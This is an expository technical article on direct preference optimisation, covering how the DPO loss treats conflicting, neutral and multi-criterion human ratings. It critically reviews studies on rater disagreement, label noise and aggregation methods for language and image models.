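# Direct preference optimisation on conflicting and neutral human ratings

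## How does direct preference optimisation turn ratings into a changed model?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, on human comparisons. A rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then shifts the model's probabilities towards the marked output and away from the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for language models, and other researchers have since extended it to image generators.

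Direct preference optimisation (DPO) grew out of an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the older procedure, developers fine-tune a model on good examples, then train a second network, the reward model, to predict which outputs raters will prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to steer the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Rafailov and colleagues describe this process as complex and often unstable. DPO drops the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and instead trains the model on a fixed set of comparisons as an ordinary classification problem. In their summarisation test, with GPT-4 as judge, the DPO model beat human-written summaries about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for the older procedure.

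Each comparison enters training with one label, but people who look at the same two outputs often disagree. When Rafailov and colleagues asked volunteers to compare summaries from their DPO model with summaries from the older procedure, two people gave the same answer 65 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses. The effect of such disagreement on the finished model depends on how the training loss works.

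### From one comparison to a loss

A rater compares two summaries of a prompt $x$, such as a long forum post, preferring one, $y_w$, and rejecting the other, $y_l$. The prompt, the two outputs and the rater's label make up a preference pair. The model being trained is the policy, $\pi_\theta$, which assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to every possible output $y$. A frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is used to measure how far the policy has moved. The derivation also assumes a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good an output is. Nobody observes this number directly, because raters only indicate which of two outputs has the higher reward.

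DPO starts from the same goal as the older procedure, which is high reward at a limited distance from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over outputs drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts probability where the reference model put little. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of output that raters have seen, since reward estimates are only trustworthy there, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The parameter $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

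This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The quantity to minimise then becomes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and the divergence reaches its lowest value, zero, exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the best policy is the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled.

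That alone is of little practical use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output. The trick in DPO is to read the formula backwards, taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

To connect rewards with labels, DPO needs a model of how raters choose. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and assumes that the chance of preferring one output depends only on the difference between two scores:

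$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of 1.1 gives about 0.75 and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Since both outputs answer the same prompt, the awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for each and disappears in the subtraction. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can evaluate. For the policy in training, that leaves each output with an implicit reward, the score that the policy assigns to it by having moved its probability up or down:

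$$s(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The difference between the implicit rewards of the two outputs in a pair is the reward margin, $d$. Choosing the policy that makes the observed labels most likely then gives the DPO loss, an average over all preference pairs:

$$d = s(y_w) - s(y_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,\log\sigma(d)\,]$$

The loss on one pair is simply $-\log\sigma(d)$.

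A training step raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-d)$. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so $d$ is zero and $\sigma(-d)$ is one half. This factor falls to about 0.05 when the margin $d$ reaches 3, and lies between one half and one for pairs that the policy still ranks against the label. Pairs that contradict the current policy therefore get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can cause a language model to degenerate.

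They also prove that writing the reward this way loses no generality. As long as the reference model gives every output some probability, any reward function can be expressed through a policy, up to a constant for each prompt that affects neither preferences nor the best policy. So if DPO misrepresents a group of raters who disagree, the cause is the assumption that they share one reward function and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, not the lack of a separate reward model. The older procedure usually makes the same assumption.

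### What β does to a divided vote

Let $\gamma$ be the true share of preferences for the first output in a pair. The loss is lowest when the policy's predicted probability matches that share, $\sigma(d)=\gamma$, which gives the ideal reward margin:

$$d^* = \log\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

For $\gamma=0.75$ this is $\log 3$, or about 1.10, whatever the value of $\beta$. (Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, print the formula with an extra $\beta$ in front. That is a slip: it does not follow from the equation they rearrange, though it does no harm at $\gamma=0.5$, the case they apply it to, where both versions give zero.)

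What does depend on $\beta$ is how far the probabilities must move to produce that margin. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give the result for a perfectly trained policy:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

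When three in four raters prefer one output, the exponent changes the odds between the outputs by a factor of $3^2=9$ at $\beta=0.5$ and $3^{10}=59{,}049$ at $\beta=0.1$. Rafailov and colleagues used both values, 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. A share of 0.75 is also realistic, since two raters drawn at random from such a population agree 62.5 per cent of the time, close to the 65 per cent in Rafailov and colleagues' study.

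| Share preferring the first output | Ideal reward margin | Change in odds at β = 0.5 | Change in odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | none | none |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 2.25-fold | 58-fold |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 9-fold | 59,049-fold |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 81-fold | 3.5 billion-fold |

These are odds between whole outputs. Spread evenly over 100 tokens (the word fragments from which a language model builds text), a factor of 59,049 is about 1.12 per token, so the policy's probabilities need not change much at any one token. But when $\beta$ is low, a three-to-one majority makes the policy almost certain to produce the preferred output rather than the other, unless the reference model strongly favoured the other.

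Even after perfect training, the model can favour the rejected summary. If the reference model made the rejected summary 20 times as likely as the preferred one, a ninefold change leaves the rejected summary ahead by 20 to 9. At $\beta=0.1$ the order would flip. $\beta$ therefore determines how much the reference model's probabilities count relative to the raters' votes. Developers usually choose it for overall performance, without any particular view of how a minority should fare.

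Real training falls well short of this ideal. Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B-DPO, a public chat model, on a set of human comparisons and found that it gave the preferred output the higher probability in only 42 per cent of cases, or 54 per cent after correcting for length. Perfect optimisation would have given 98 or 99 per cent at the median $\beta$ they tried. They also found that DPO rarely reverses the reference model's ranking of two outputs. The formula is best read as a description of the loss's target, because it is a poor guide to where a given model ends up.

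### Why a single label looks unanimous

The ideal margin assumes that the true share is available. Suppose four people rate a pair, three choose the first output, and all four labels go into training. The three votes for the first output pull the margin up with a combined weight proportional to $3\,\sigma(-d)$, and the fourth vote pulls it down with a weight proportional to $\sigma(d)$, with the same constant in both. The margin settles at $d=\log 3$, where the two weights are equal.

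When a pair has only one label, no opposing label limits the margin. The observed share $\gamma$ is 1, so $\log(\gamma/(1-\gamma))$ is infinite and the loss $-\log\sigma(d)$ keeps falling as the margin $d$ grows. The loss is the same whether the label records one rater's hesitant choice or the unanimous verdict of a thousand raters. Chen, Malladi and colleagues warn against confusing the two, and add that the great majority of preference datasets either have a single rater per pair or publish only an aggregate label.

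The reference model offers less protection than one might expect. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in their survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that DPO's penalty holds only at the optimal solution and does not restrain the policy before it gets there. When the optimum lies at infinity, only the learning rate and the end of training limit how far the policy moves. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) cites the same concern from earlier work by Azar and colleagues, that DPO can drift towards deterministic outputs. That earlier work proposes identity policy optimisation, which replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one that has a finite target for every pair.

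One experiment suggests how large margins can become when labels all point one way. Chen, Yang and colleagues trained a translation model with DPO on the best and worst of 32 candidate translations for each sentence, as ranked by an automatic quality score. On new pairs of the same kind, at $\beta=0.1$, the average margin was 8.2, which corresponds to a predicted vote of more than 3,000 to 1. This may be fine for pairs that really are that lopsided, but we can't tell from a single human label whether a pair is.

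A label from one randomly chosen rater, however, is noisy but unbiased, whereas a majority label is biased towards the more common preference. If the true share preferring one response is 0.75, about a quarter of single-rater labels over many similar pairs will favour the other response. Because the same network learns from all these pairs, the conflicting labels can partly restore the true share, although a large model that passes over its data repeatedly may memorise the individual labels instead. A majority vote discards the minority's votes on each pair before training begins. If developers ask three raters per pair and keep only the majority label, the true share of 0.75 becomes 0.84 in the data, and the target change in odds at $\beta=0.1$ rises from about 59,000-fold to about 21 million-fold. Collecting more pairs in this way does not recover the discarded votes, and asking more raters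 about each pair before taking the majority increases the distortion.

### The version for images

An image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. It learns to do this by predicting the noise that developers have added to existing images. The DPO loss requires the probability of a finished image, which is hard to compute because very many denoising paths can lead to the same picture. Wallace and colleagues (2023) addressed this with Diffusion-DPO. According to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), they defined the objective over the whole denoising path and obtained the intermediate steps by adding noise to the two images in the pair.

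Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, restate the resulting loss in terms of denoising errors. For a noise sample $\epsilon$, the policy's prediction $\epsilon_\theta$ and the reference model's prediction $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$,

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}-\epsilon\|^2, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log\sigma\big(-\beta(\mathcal{L}^w-\mathcal{L}^l)\big)$$

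where $\mathcal{L}^w$ belongs to the preferred image and $\mathcal{L}^l$ to the rejected one. An image earns a high implicit reward if the policy has become better than the reference model at removing noise from it. The logic is the same as for text, but the units are not. $\beta$ now multiplies a difference in squared errors, whose size depends on the dimensions of the image representation, and the step from log-probabilities to errors drops constants that vary with the noise level. A $\beta$ from an image experiment therefore cannot go into the table above, and a higher figure there does not by itself mean that the model stays closer to its starting point.

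Image generation also shows that the loss controls only the margin between preferred and rejected outputs. When Fu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly available image generator, the margin widened as intended, but denoising errors rose on both the preferred and the rejected images. The margin widened because the errors rose faster on the rejected ones. Their remedy scales down the push against the rejected image whenever it would damage the preferred one. A growing margin during training is therefore weak evidence that the model is producing more of what people asked for.

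### What one label can hide

Suppose that 75 per cent of the labels from many raters favour output A and 25 per cent favour output B. Very different populations of raters can produce this split.

The raters may differ from each other. Three quarters of them firmly prefer A, the rest just as firmly prefer B, and all would answer the same way next week. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, model this with rater types, groups that each have their own reward function. Even if every type follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, they show, the mixture in general does not. (With enough data, DPO then orders outputs by Borda count, the probability that a random rater prefers an output to a randomly drawn alternative.)

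Suppose half the raters give three outputs the rewards 4, 2 and 0, while the other half value all three equally and choose at random. Across all raters, the first output beats the second 69 per cent of the time, and the second beats the third equally often. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to those two figures would predict that the first beats the third 83 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 74 per cent. More data would not close this gap, because no single set of scores fits all three comparisons.

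The conflict may also lie within each person. For example, A may be more accurate and B easier to read, and every rater may notice both qualities but choose A for its accuracy three times out of four. Each named quality is a criterion, and the label does not record which criterion decided the choice. Raheja and Pochhi point out that preferences can run in a circle when different attributes dominate different comparisons, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. A single score cannot represent a circle, because A would have to score higher than itself.

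If half the raters favour A and the other half have no preference, a form with only two buttons forces the second half to choose. They will split evenly, so A again gets 75 per cent of the votes. In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper explained such cases by a threshold of perception, below which a judge cannot express a real preference. Their model gives ties their own probability, and Chen, Yang and colleagues build it into a variant of DPO. In standard DPO, a pair on which nobody has a preference should leave the reference model's odds unchanged, since the ideal margin at $\gamma=0.5$ is zero. But a single forced label on that pair pushes the margin away from zero in an arbitrary direction.

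The remaining possibility is rater error. Everyone might prefer A, while half the labels come from people who clicked without reading. Those clicks also split evenly between the two responses.

All four populations give DPO the same share, the same ideal margin of 1.10 and the same ninefold or 59,000-fold change in odds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that share means that every rater mildly prefers A and chooses it three times in four. This comes closest to describing the people torn between accuracy and readability, but only when there are just two outputs to compare. It is badly wrong for the divided population, where nobody's preference is mild.

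More labels help most when the disagreement comes from error. Careless clicks that favour neither side pull the share towards one half without changing which output is ahead, so a large enough sample will still identify A as better. In the other cases, more labels from the same two-button form only measure the 75 per cent more precisely, so telling these cases apart requires different questions. Asking the same rater twice distinguishes firm differences between people from random choices, a neutral option records the absence of preference, and separate ratings for accuracy and readability show a conflict between criteria.

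## How much does the handling of disagreement change a language model?

When several people rate the same output differently, developers can keep every rating, average them, take a majority vote or drop the outputs that people disagree about. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried each of these with DPO on seven language models. They also varied who gave the ratings and how fine the rating scale was. Their main result, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, was that keeping every rating cut toxicity roughly 53 per cent more than majority voting did. The arithmetic is right, but much of that advantage probably comes from having more training data.

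### The ratings

The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants. Each person read five prompts, each with a chatbot's response, and rated every response on five criteria: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings, all on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

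All the prompts touched on gender. Wizard-Vicuna-7B, an openly available chatbot without safety filtering, wrote the responses. Some were written under instructions such as to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy, so the responses ranged from kind to very offensive. Participants rated 1,761 distinct prompt-response pairs, with about three raters per pair.

Raters gave differing scores about 85 per cent of the time, under a broad definition that counts even one "agree" beside two "strongly agree" ratings. Three people choosing at random among five points would differ 96 per cent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha is more informative, because it is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. For toxicity, alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each of the groups that Ali and colleagues compared, such as women or conservatives. So the raters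 shared some sense of what is toxic, but people in the same group still disagreed a lot.

The differences between groups are smaller than the abstract makes them sound. It reports that men rated responses 18 per cent less toxic than women did, which is really an odds ratio of 0.82 from a regression. If half of women's ratings called a response toxic, about 45 per cent of men's would. Black participants had 44 per cent higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27 per cent higher odds than liberals. (The abstract gives 27.9 per cent for conservatives, but that figure belongs to sensitivity.)

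### From scores to preference pairs

DPO needs pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but the participants had rated responses one at a time. According to the supplement, the response rated higher on the chosen criterion became the preferred one, and the lower-rated response the rejected one. For toxicity, "higher" must mean less toxic, since training made the models less toxic.

This conversion discards the size of the gap between two scores. Differences of one point and four points produce the same kind of pair and the same loss. Two equal scores give no ranking, and the supplement has no rule for using them.

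The supplement also doesn't explain how the researchers paired responses. Each participant saw five randomly drawn responses, so hardly anyone can have rated two responses to the same prompt. Even if every prompt came with all five versions of its response, we would expect only about 25 such cases across the whole study. Most preference pairs must therefore compare scores from two different people. In an ordinary preference pair, the same rater sees both outputs, so it doesn't matter whether that rater is strict or lenient. Here, a response could lose because its rater was strict. Averaging several ratings or training on more pairs reduces this noise.

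The researchers fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all "uncensored" versions that rarely refuse requests. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the new responses for toxicity on a continuous scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as a yes or no. Two experts checked 50 responses and agreed with the automatic scores 85 per cent of the time. The effects below are averages over the seven models, compared with the same models before fine-tuning unless stated otherwise.

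### Keeping, averaging or voting

The 53 per cent figure comes from comparing five ways of treating disagreement, using the toxicity ratings. The data column is calculated from the numbers of ratings and responses in the study, before any pairing.

| Treatment of disagreement | Data left for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 ratings | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | 1,761 scores | −0.229 |
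| Majority vote, ties broken at random | 1,761 scores | −0.158 |
| One rater's score | 1,761 scores | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | about 260 scores | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal, and that majority votes and consensus filtering suppress minority perspectives and weaken alignment. But the amount of training data also changes with the way disagreement is handled. Raters agreed fully on only about 15 per cent of responses, so consensus filtering removes most of them, and the researchers acknowledge in the supplement that it leaves fewer examples. They report no matching of dataset sizes for this comparison, although they gave each demographic group an equal number of ratings and used datasets of the same size to compare DPO with another training method.

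The table row for using a single rater's score per response comes close to the missing control. It keeps roughly the same mix of opinions as using all the scores, and mainly changes the volume of data, which falls to about a third. The reduction in toxicity falls from 0.242 to 0.146. This is no better than the 0.158 reduction from a majority vote on the same number of responses, although the majority vote is supposed to be the method that silences minorities.

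With about three raters and a five-point scale, many responses have no majority. Two raters who differ always produce a tie, and three raters choosing at random would all pick different points 48 per cent of the time. The researchers broke ties at random, so the majority vote for many responses was one rater's score. This may be why the two methods performed similarly.

The result for averaging is harder to explain by lost perspectives. Averaging used the same 1,761 responses as the vote and did almost as well as keeping every rating, yet it removes disagreement as thoroughly as a vote does. If one person strongly agrees that a response is toxic and another strongly disagrees, the average is "neutral", which neither of them said. But averaging also cancels out individual strictness and carelessness, so we would expect it to do well if much of the disagreement were noise around a shared judgement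 of toxicity.

There are still good reasons to keep every rating. Doing so gave the best results, requires nothing more once people have given the ratings, and avoids the distortion that a majority vote introduces. But the experiment can't show how much of the benefit comes from preserving disagreement. A fair test would train on random samples of the full set, matched in size to the smaller datasets.

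### Is the less toxic model more inclusive?

In the paper's discussion, the researchers go further and say that inclusive approaches enhance safety. This follows from the toxicity scores only if a lower score means that the model serves more kinds of people. GPT-4o-mini gives each response a single score, which doesn't show whether women, men, conservatives or Black participants would be happier with it. A model that refused every request would get an excellent toxicity score without helping anyone. The participants also rated helpfulness, but the researchers didn't measure whether training changed how helpful the models were.

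In the experiment on demographic groups, the researchers trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from each group. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. On this measure, a difference of 0.05 means that GPT-4o-mini judged about five more responses in a hundred to be emotionally aware. Training on women's rather than men's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.035. All three differences were statistically significant.

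GPT-4o-mini may judge emotional awareness by a standard closer to that of White and liberal raters, so this result doesn't establish that their ratings teach emotional awareness better. The study can't rule out that Black participants might prefer the model trained on Black participants' ratings, because no participant saw the trained models. The results most clearly show that the choice of raters measurably affects the model even when the amount of data is equal. Judging whether a group is better served would require new raters from that group to compare the models' outputs.

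Changing whose ratings were used also had an effect only on the criterion being rated. Switching from men's to women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness, and changing which group rated emotional awareness did not significantly change toxicity.

### Finer scales, two objectives and a different algorithm

The researchers also converted the five-point toxicity ratings into a three-point scale and a binary one. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. They attribute the larger reductions to the extra information in a finer scale. This explanation has some merit, but DPO never receives the intensity of a rating, so a finer scale can only help by ranking more responses. Responses rated "agree" and "strongly agree" can be ranked on the five-point scale but tie on the other two, and the binary version also discards every neutral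 rating. The number of usable pairs may therefore partly explain these differences too.

(The reported significance tests are puzzling. The gap between five points and two has a p-value of 0.0141, and the much smaller gap between five and three, which the text calls marginal, has 0.0140. One of these may be a misprint.)

Nobody in the study actually used a binary form, so we don't know what the people who chose "neutral" would have answered on one.

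The last experiment trained a model on pooled preference pairs for toxicity and emotional awareness. These criteria can conflict, since participants who found a response emotionally aware also called it toxic about a fifth of the time. Training on the pooled pairs reduced toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.243 for toxicity pairs alone. Pooling barely changed the improvement in emotional awareness, which was 0.084 with both criteria, 0.083 with emotional awareness alone and 0.068 with toxicity alone. These differences were not significant.

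Training on emotional awareness alone also cut toxicity by about 0.146, as much as training on toxicity ratings with one rater per response. Much of the effect may therefore be a general shift towards responses that people like better, which DPO can learn from either set of ratings. However, adding pairs from a second criterion did not reduce toxicity further, so the amount of data does not fully explain the results.

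The researchers also compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, each response gets a numerical reward, and training favours those above the group's average. With the pooled data, GRPO reduced toxicity by only 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029, so DPO's effect on toxicity was about eight times as large. However, GRPO needs rewards for newly written responses, and the supplement defines the rewards through human ratings, which exist only for the original responses. It describes no separate reward model that could score new ones. Without knowing how the researchers scored the new responses, I would put little weight on the size of DPO's advantage.

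### What if the dissenting rater is just wrong?

Researchers have long treated disagreement as a sign of unreliable ratings. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier estimates that often between 20 and 40 per cent of the pairs in modern preference datasets are corrupted or inconsistent, and that ten percentage points more label noise can lower a model's win rate by tens of points. If such errors are the main source of disagreement, keeping every rating at full weight also trains the model on the mistakes.

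RE-PO assumes that each pair has one noise-free preference, the label people would give if nobody made errors. It then estimates a reliability $\eta$ for each rater, which is the share of that rater's labels that match this underlying preference. Let $p$ be the probability that the current policy gives to the preference on the label. The confidence that the label is correct is then

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

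Training alternates between computing these confidences and updating the policy and the reliabilities. Each update sets a rater's reliability to the average confidence in that rater's labels. The practical version updates this average gradually from one batch to the next.

RE-PO largely discounts the surprising labels that have the most influence in standard DPO. In standard DPO, a label raises the reward margin in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the policy gives that label, so a label with a probability of 5 per cent has a strength of 0.95. In RE-PO the strength is $w-p$, where $w$ is the confidence that the label is correct. For the same label, this is about 0.27 if the rater's reliability, $\eta$, is 0.9, and 0.02 if it is 0.6. Cao and colleagues write that a very low confidence flips the direction of training, but by their formula this happens only if $\eta$ is below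 one half.

RE-PO's formula can't distinguish a coherent minority from raters who make many mistakes. Suppose three quarters of raters consistently prefer one kind of answer and the rest consistently prefer the other. Once the policy has learned the majority's preference, the minority's labels contradict it, so the minority's estimated reliability falls. If it falls below one half, RE-PO counts each of their votes as evidence for the output they voted against. A real minority will agree with the majority on many pairs, so its votes would usually lose influence rather than be reversed.

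RE-PO improves benchmark scores. Cao and colleagues tested it on MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons with labels from 227 identified raters. They used the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares the trained model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers, and the score is corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers. RE-PO raised the score of the DPO-trained Llama-3-8B from 36.7 to 41.1 per cent and that of Mistral-7B from 28.8 to 31.8 per cent. The gains persisted with a different language model as judge.

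We can't tell from this kind of win rate whether the raters who lost influence were careless or held unusual views, or whether people like them would be less happy with the new model. It also isn't clear that identifying unreliable raters caused the improvement. In their main experiments, the researchers used datasets without rater identities and treated all labels as coming from one virtual rater, yet the DPO-trained Mistral model still rose from 28.5 to 35.5. Reducing the influence of surprising labels may be enough. The size of the gain also depends on the starting value for reliability. A value of 0.9 gave 35.5, while the three other values they tried gave between 30.9 and 31.4.

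In a controlled test, the researchers treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth, added known amounts of noise, and found that the estimated reliabilities tracked the real ones closely. This is good evidence that RE-PO can measure noise when there is a single right answer, but the test doesn't show how often human preference data has one.

### Why people disagreed in MultiPref

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined disagreements in MultiPref and a second dataset, HelpSteer2. After setting aside cases with only ties or slight preferences, they found diverging preferences in about 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs. They sorted samples of these pairs by likely cause, allowing more than one cause per pair.

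Length was the most common cause of disagreement, contributing to 38 per cent of cases in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2. Someone who asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift might want an answer of 53 words or one of 356. Formatting contributed to 20 and 32 per cent of cases respectively, and ambiguous prompts to 20 and 22 per cent. Errors in the responses, such as made-up facts that some raters miss, contributed to 14 and 24 per cent.

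This counts against assuming that every pair has one noise-free preference, since there is no correct length for advice about necklaces. But the evidence is limited because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the responses. Three of them sorted the same examples independently and agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement). They could also attribute a disagreement to length when one rater had chosen the worse response in a hurry.

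Zhang and colleagues also tested how reward models score pairs of responses that divide raters. Ideally, the two responses would get similar rewards. The researchers trained a model on aggregated ratings to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores. On pairs where the raters agreed on a winner, the predicted scores differed by 1.57 points on average. Where raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, the gap was still 1.34, compared with 0.86 for pairs that most raters considered tied.

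The researchers report that models trained on every individual label still treated divisive pairs much like agreed ones. The Bradley-Terry model for MultiPref did become less confident overall, and the average probability it gave the preferred response on agreed pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.67. These were reward models from 2024, so the result doesn't transfer directly to DPO, but it suggests that keeping dissenting labels in the data doesn't guarantee that a model will learn which pairs people disagree on.

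The same study found that language models used as judges tend to pick a clear winner even when people disagree, and that they mark down models for refusing an unsafe request or asking what an ambiguous prompt means. This is another reason to be cautious about AlpacaEval 2, which uses such a judge. A method that pushes a model towards confident, one-sided answers could raise its score there while pleasing fewer people.

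### Error, variation and more than one acceptable answer

Each view of disagreement can be right about some labels. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, distinguish annotation errors, where someone misreads the instructions or clicks the wrong button, from human label variation, where people have valid reasons to differ. Better training and clearer guidelines can reduce the errors. They argue that the variation should stay in the data for its own sake, even if it doesn't improve a model's performance.

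They concede that separating the two is hard in practice, and their main request is that each rater's labels be published. With only a majority label, nobody can estimate rater reliability as RE-PO does or look for groups with different preferences. Where a single decision is unavoidable, Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding ruling and record dissenting opinions beside it.

Sometimes raters disagree only because they have to pick a winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysian participants mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, without choosing between them. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Three people judged the responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79 per cent of the prompts,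 at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three people, so picking a single winner would discard at least one response that most of them accepted.

That percentage is less striking given that participants accepted 65 per cent of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would have had two or more accepted responses. The percentage therefore can't establish Chua and colleagues' claim that the discarded answers reflect coherent cultural perspectives. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. On a question about solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, the winning response gave pragmatic advice, while participants accepted a losing one because it balanced moral principle against career obligations.

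They did not train a model, but DPO would treat an acceptable response that narrowly lost the same way as an offensive or false one. Keeping every rater's label reduces this effect only if some raters prefer the losing response. When all raters have the same slight preference, their labels are unanimous and contain no disagreement to preserve.

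## What is lost when ratings on several criteria become one label?

DPO can receive a misleading label even from a careful rater if the form asks about several criteria and training accepts only one winner. In *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) showed Montreal residents pairs of images of public spaces and asked them to compare each pair on three criteria, drawn at random from accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. For each criterion, the resident moved a slider between −1 (a strong preference for the left image) and +1 (a strong preference for the right). A majority vote over the three criteria then decided the winner, and the researchers used these labels to train an image generator with DPO.

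Suppose a resident sets the sliders at −0.9 for safety, +0.1 for comfort and +0.1 for invitingness. The resident rates the right image higher on two of the three criteria, so it becomes the preferred output, even though the mean of the three sliders is −0.23, which favours the left. If the left image shows a well-lit square and the right one a dark underpass with slightly nicer benches, most people would prefer the left.

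Votes can also go wrong when nobody's preference is stronger than anybody else's. Here five raters judge the same pair on three criteria:

| Rater | Safety | Comfort | Invitingness | Rater's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | left | left | left |
| 2 | left | left | left | left |
| 3 | left | right | right | right |
| 4 | right | left | right | right |
| 5 | right | right | left | right |
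| Result | left, 3–2 | left, 3–2 | left, 3–2 | right, 3–2 |

Most raters' labels favour the right image, even though the left image wins on every criterion. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox, where a party can win an election even though its rival has majority support on each issue. If all five labels go into training, 60 per cent favour the right image, so the ideal reward margin is 0.41 in its favour. Training on the fifteen separate judgements would give the left image the same margin, because 60 per cent of them favour it. Adding more raters with the same mix of views would not remove the contradiction.

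The random draw of criteria also adds error. A resident who prefers the left image on four of the six criteria would still be recorded as preferring the right image in 4 of the 20 possible draws of three criteria.

### Strength, criterion and conflict

A majority vote over criteria discards the strength of each preference, since a slider at −0.9 counts the same as one at −0.1. More ratings can restore some of this information because people are inconsistent. If the resident repeats the task and each of her two weak preferences puts its slider on the right only 55 per cent of the time, both sliders land on the right in about 30 per cent of repeats, and the left image wins the other 70 per cent. But if her weak preferences are steady, the right image wins every time, and the repeats don't show how weak those preferences are.

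The label also does not record which criteria decided the result. From many pairs, the network can still learn which visible features preferred images tend to have, and so reach some compromise between the criteria. But it cannot learn to make an image safer on request, because nothing in the data connects any feature with safety in particular.

The vote hides conflict between criteria. With one label per criterion, a 2–1 split would hold the margin at $\log 2$, or about 0.69, but the vote gives it the same label as a 3–0 result.

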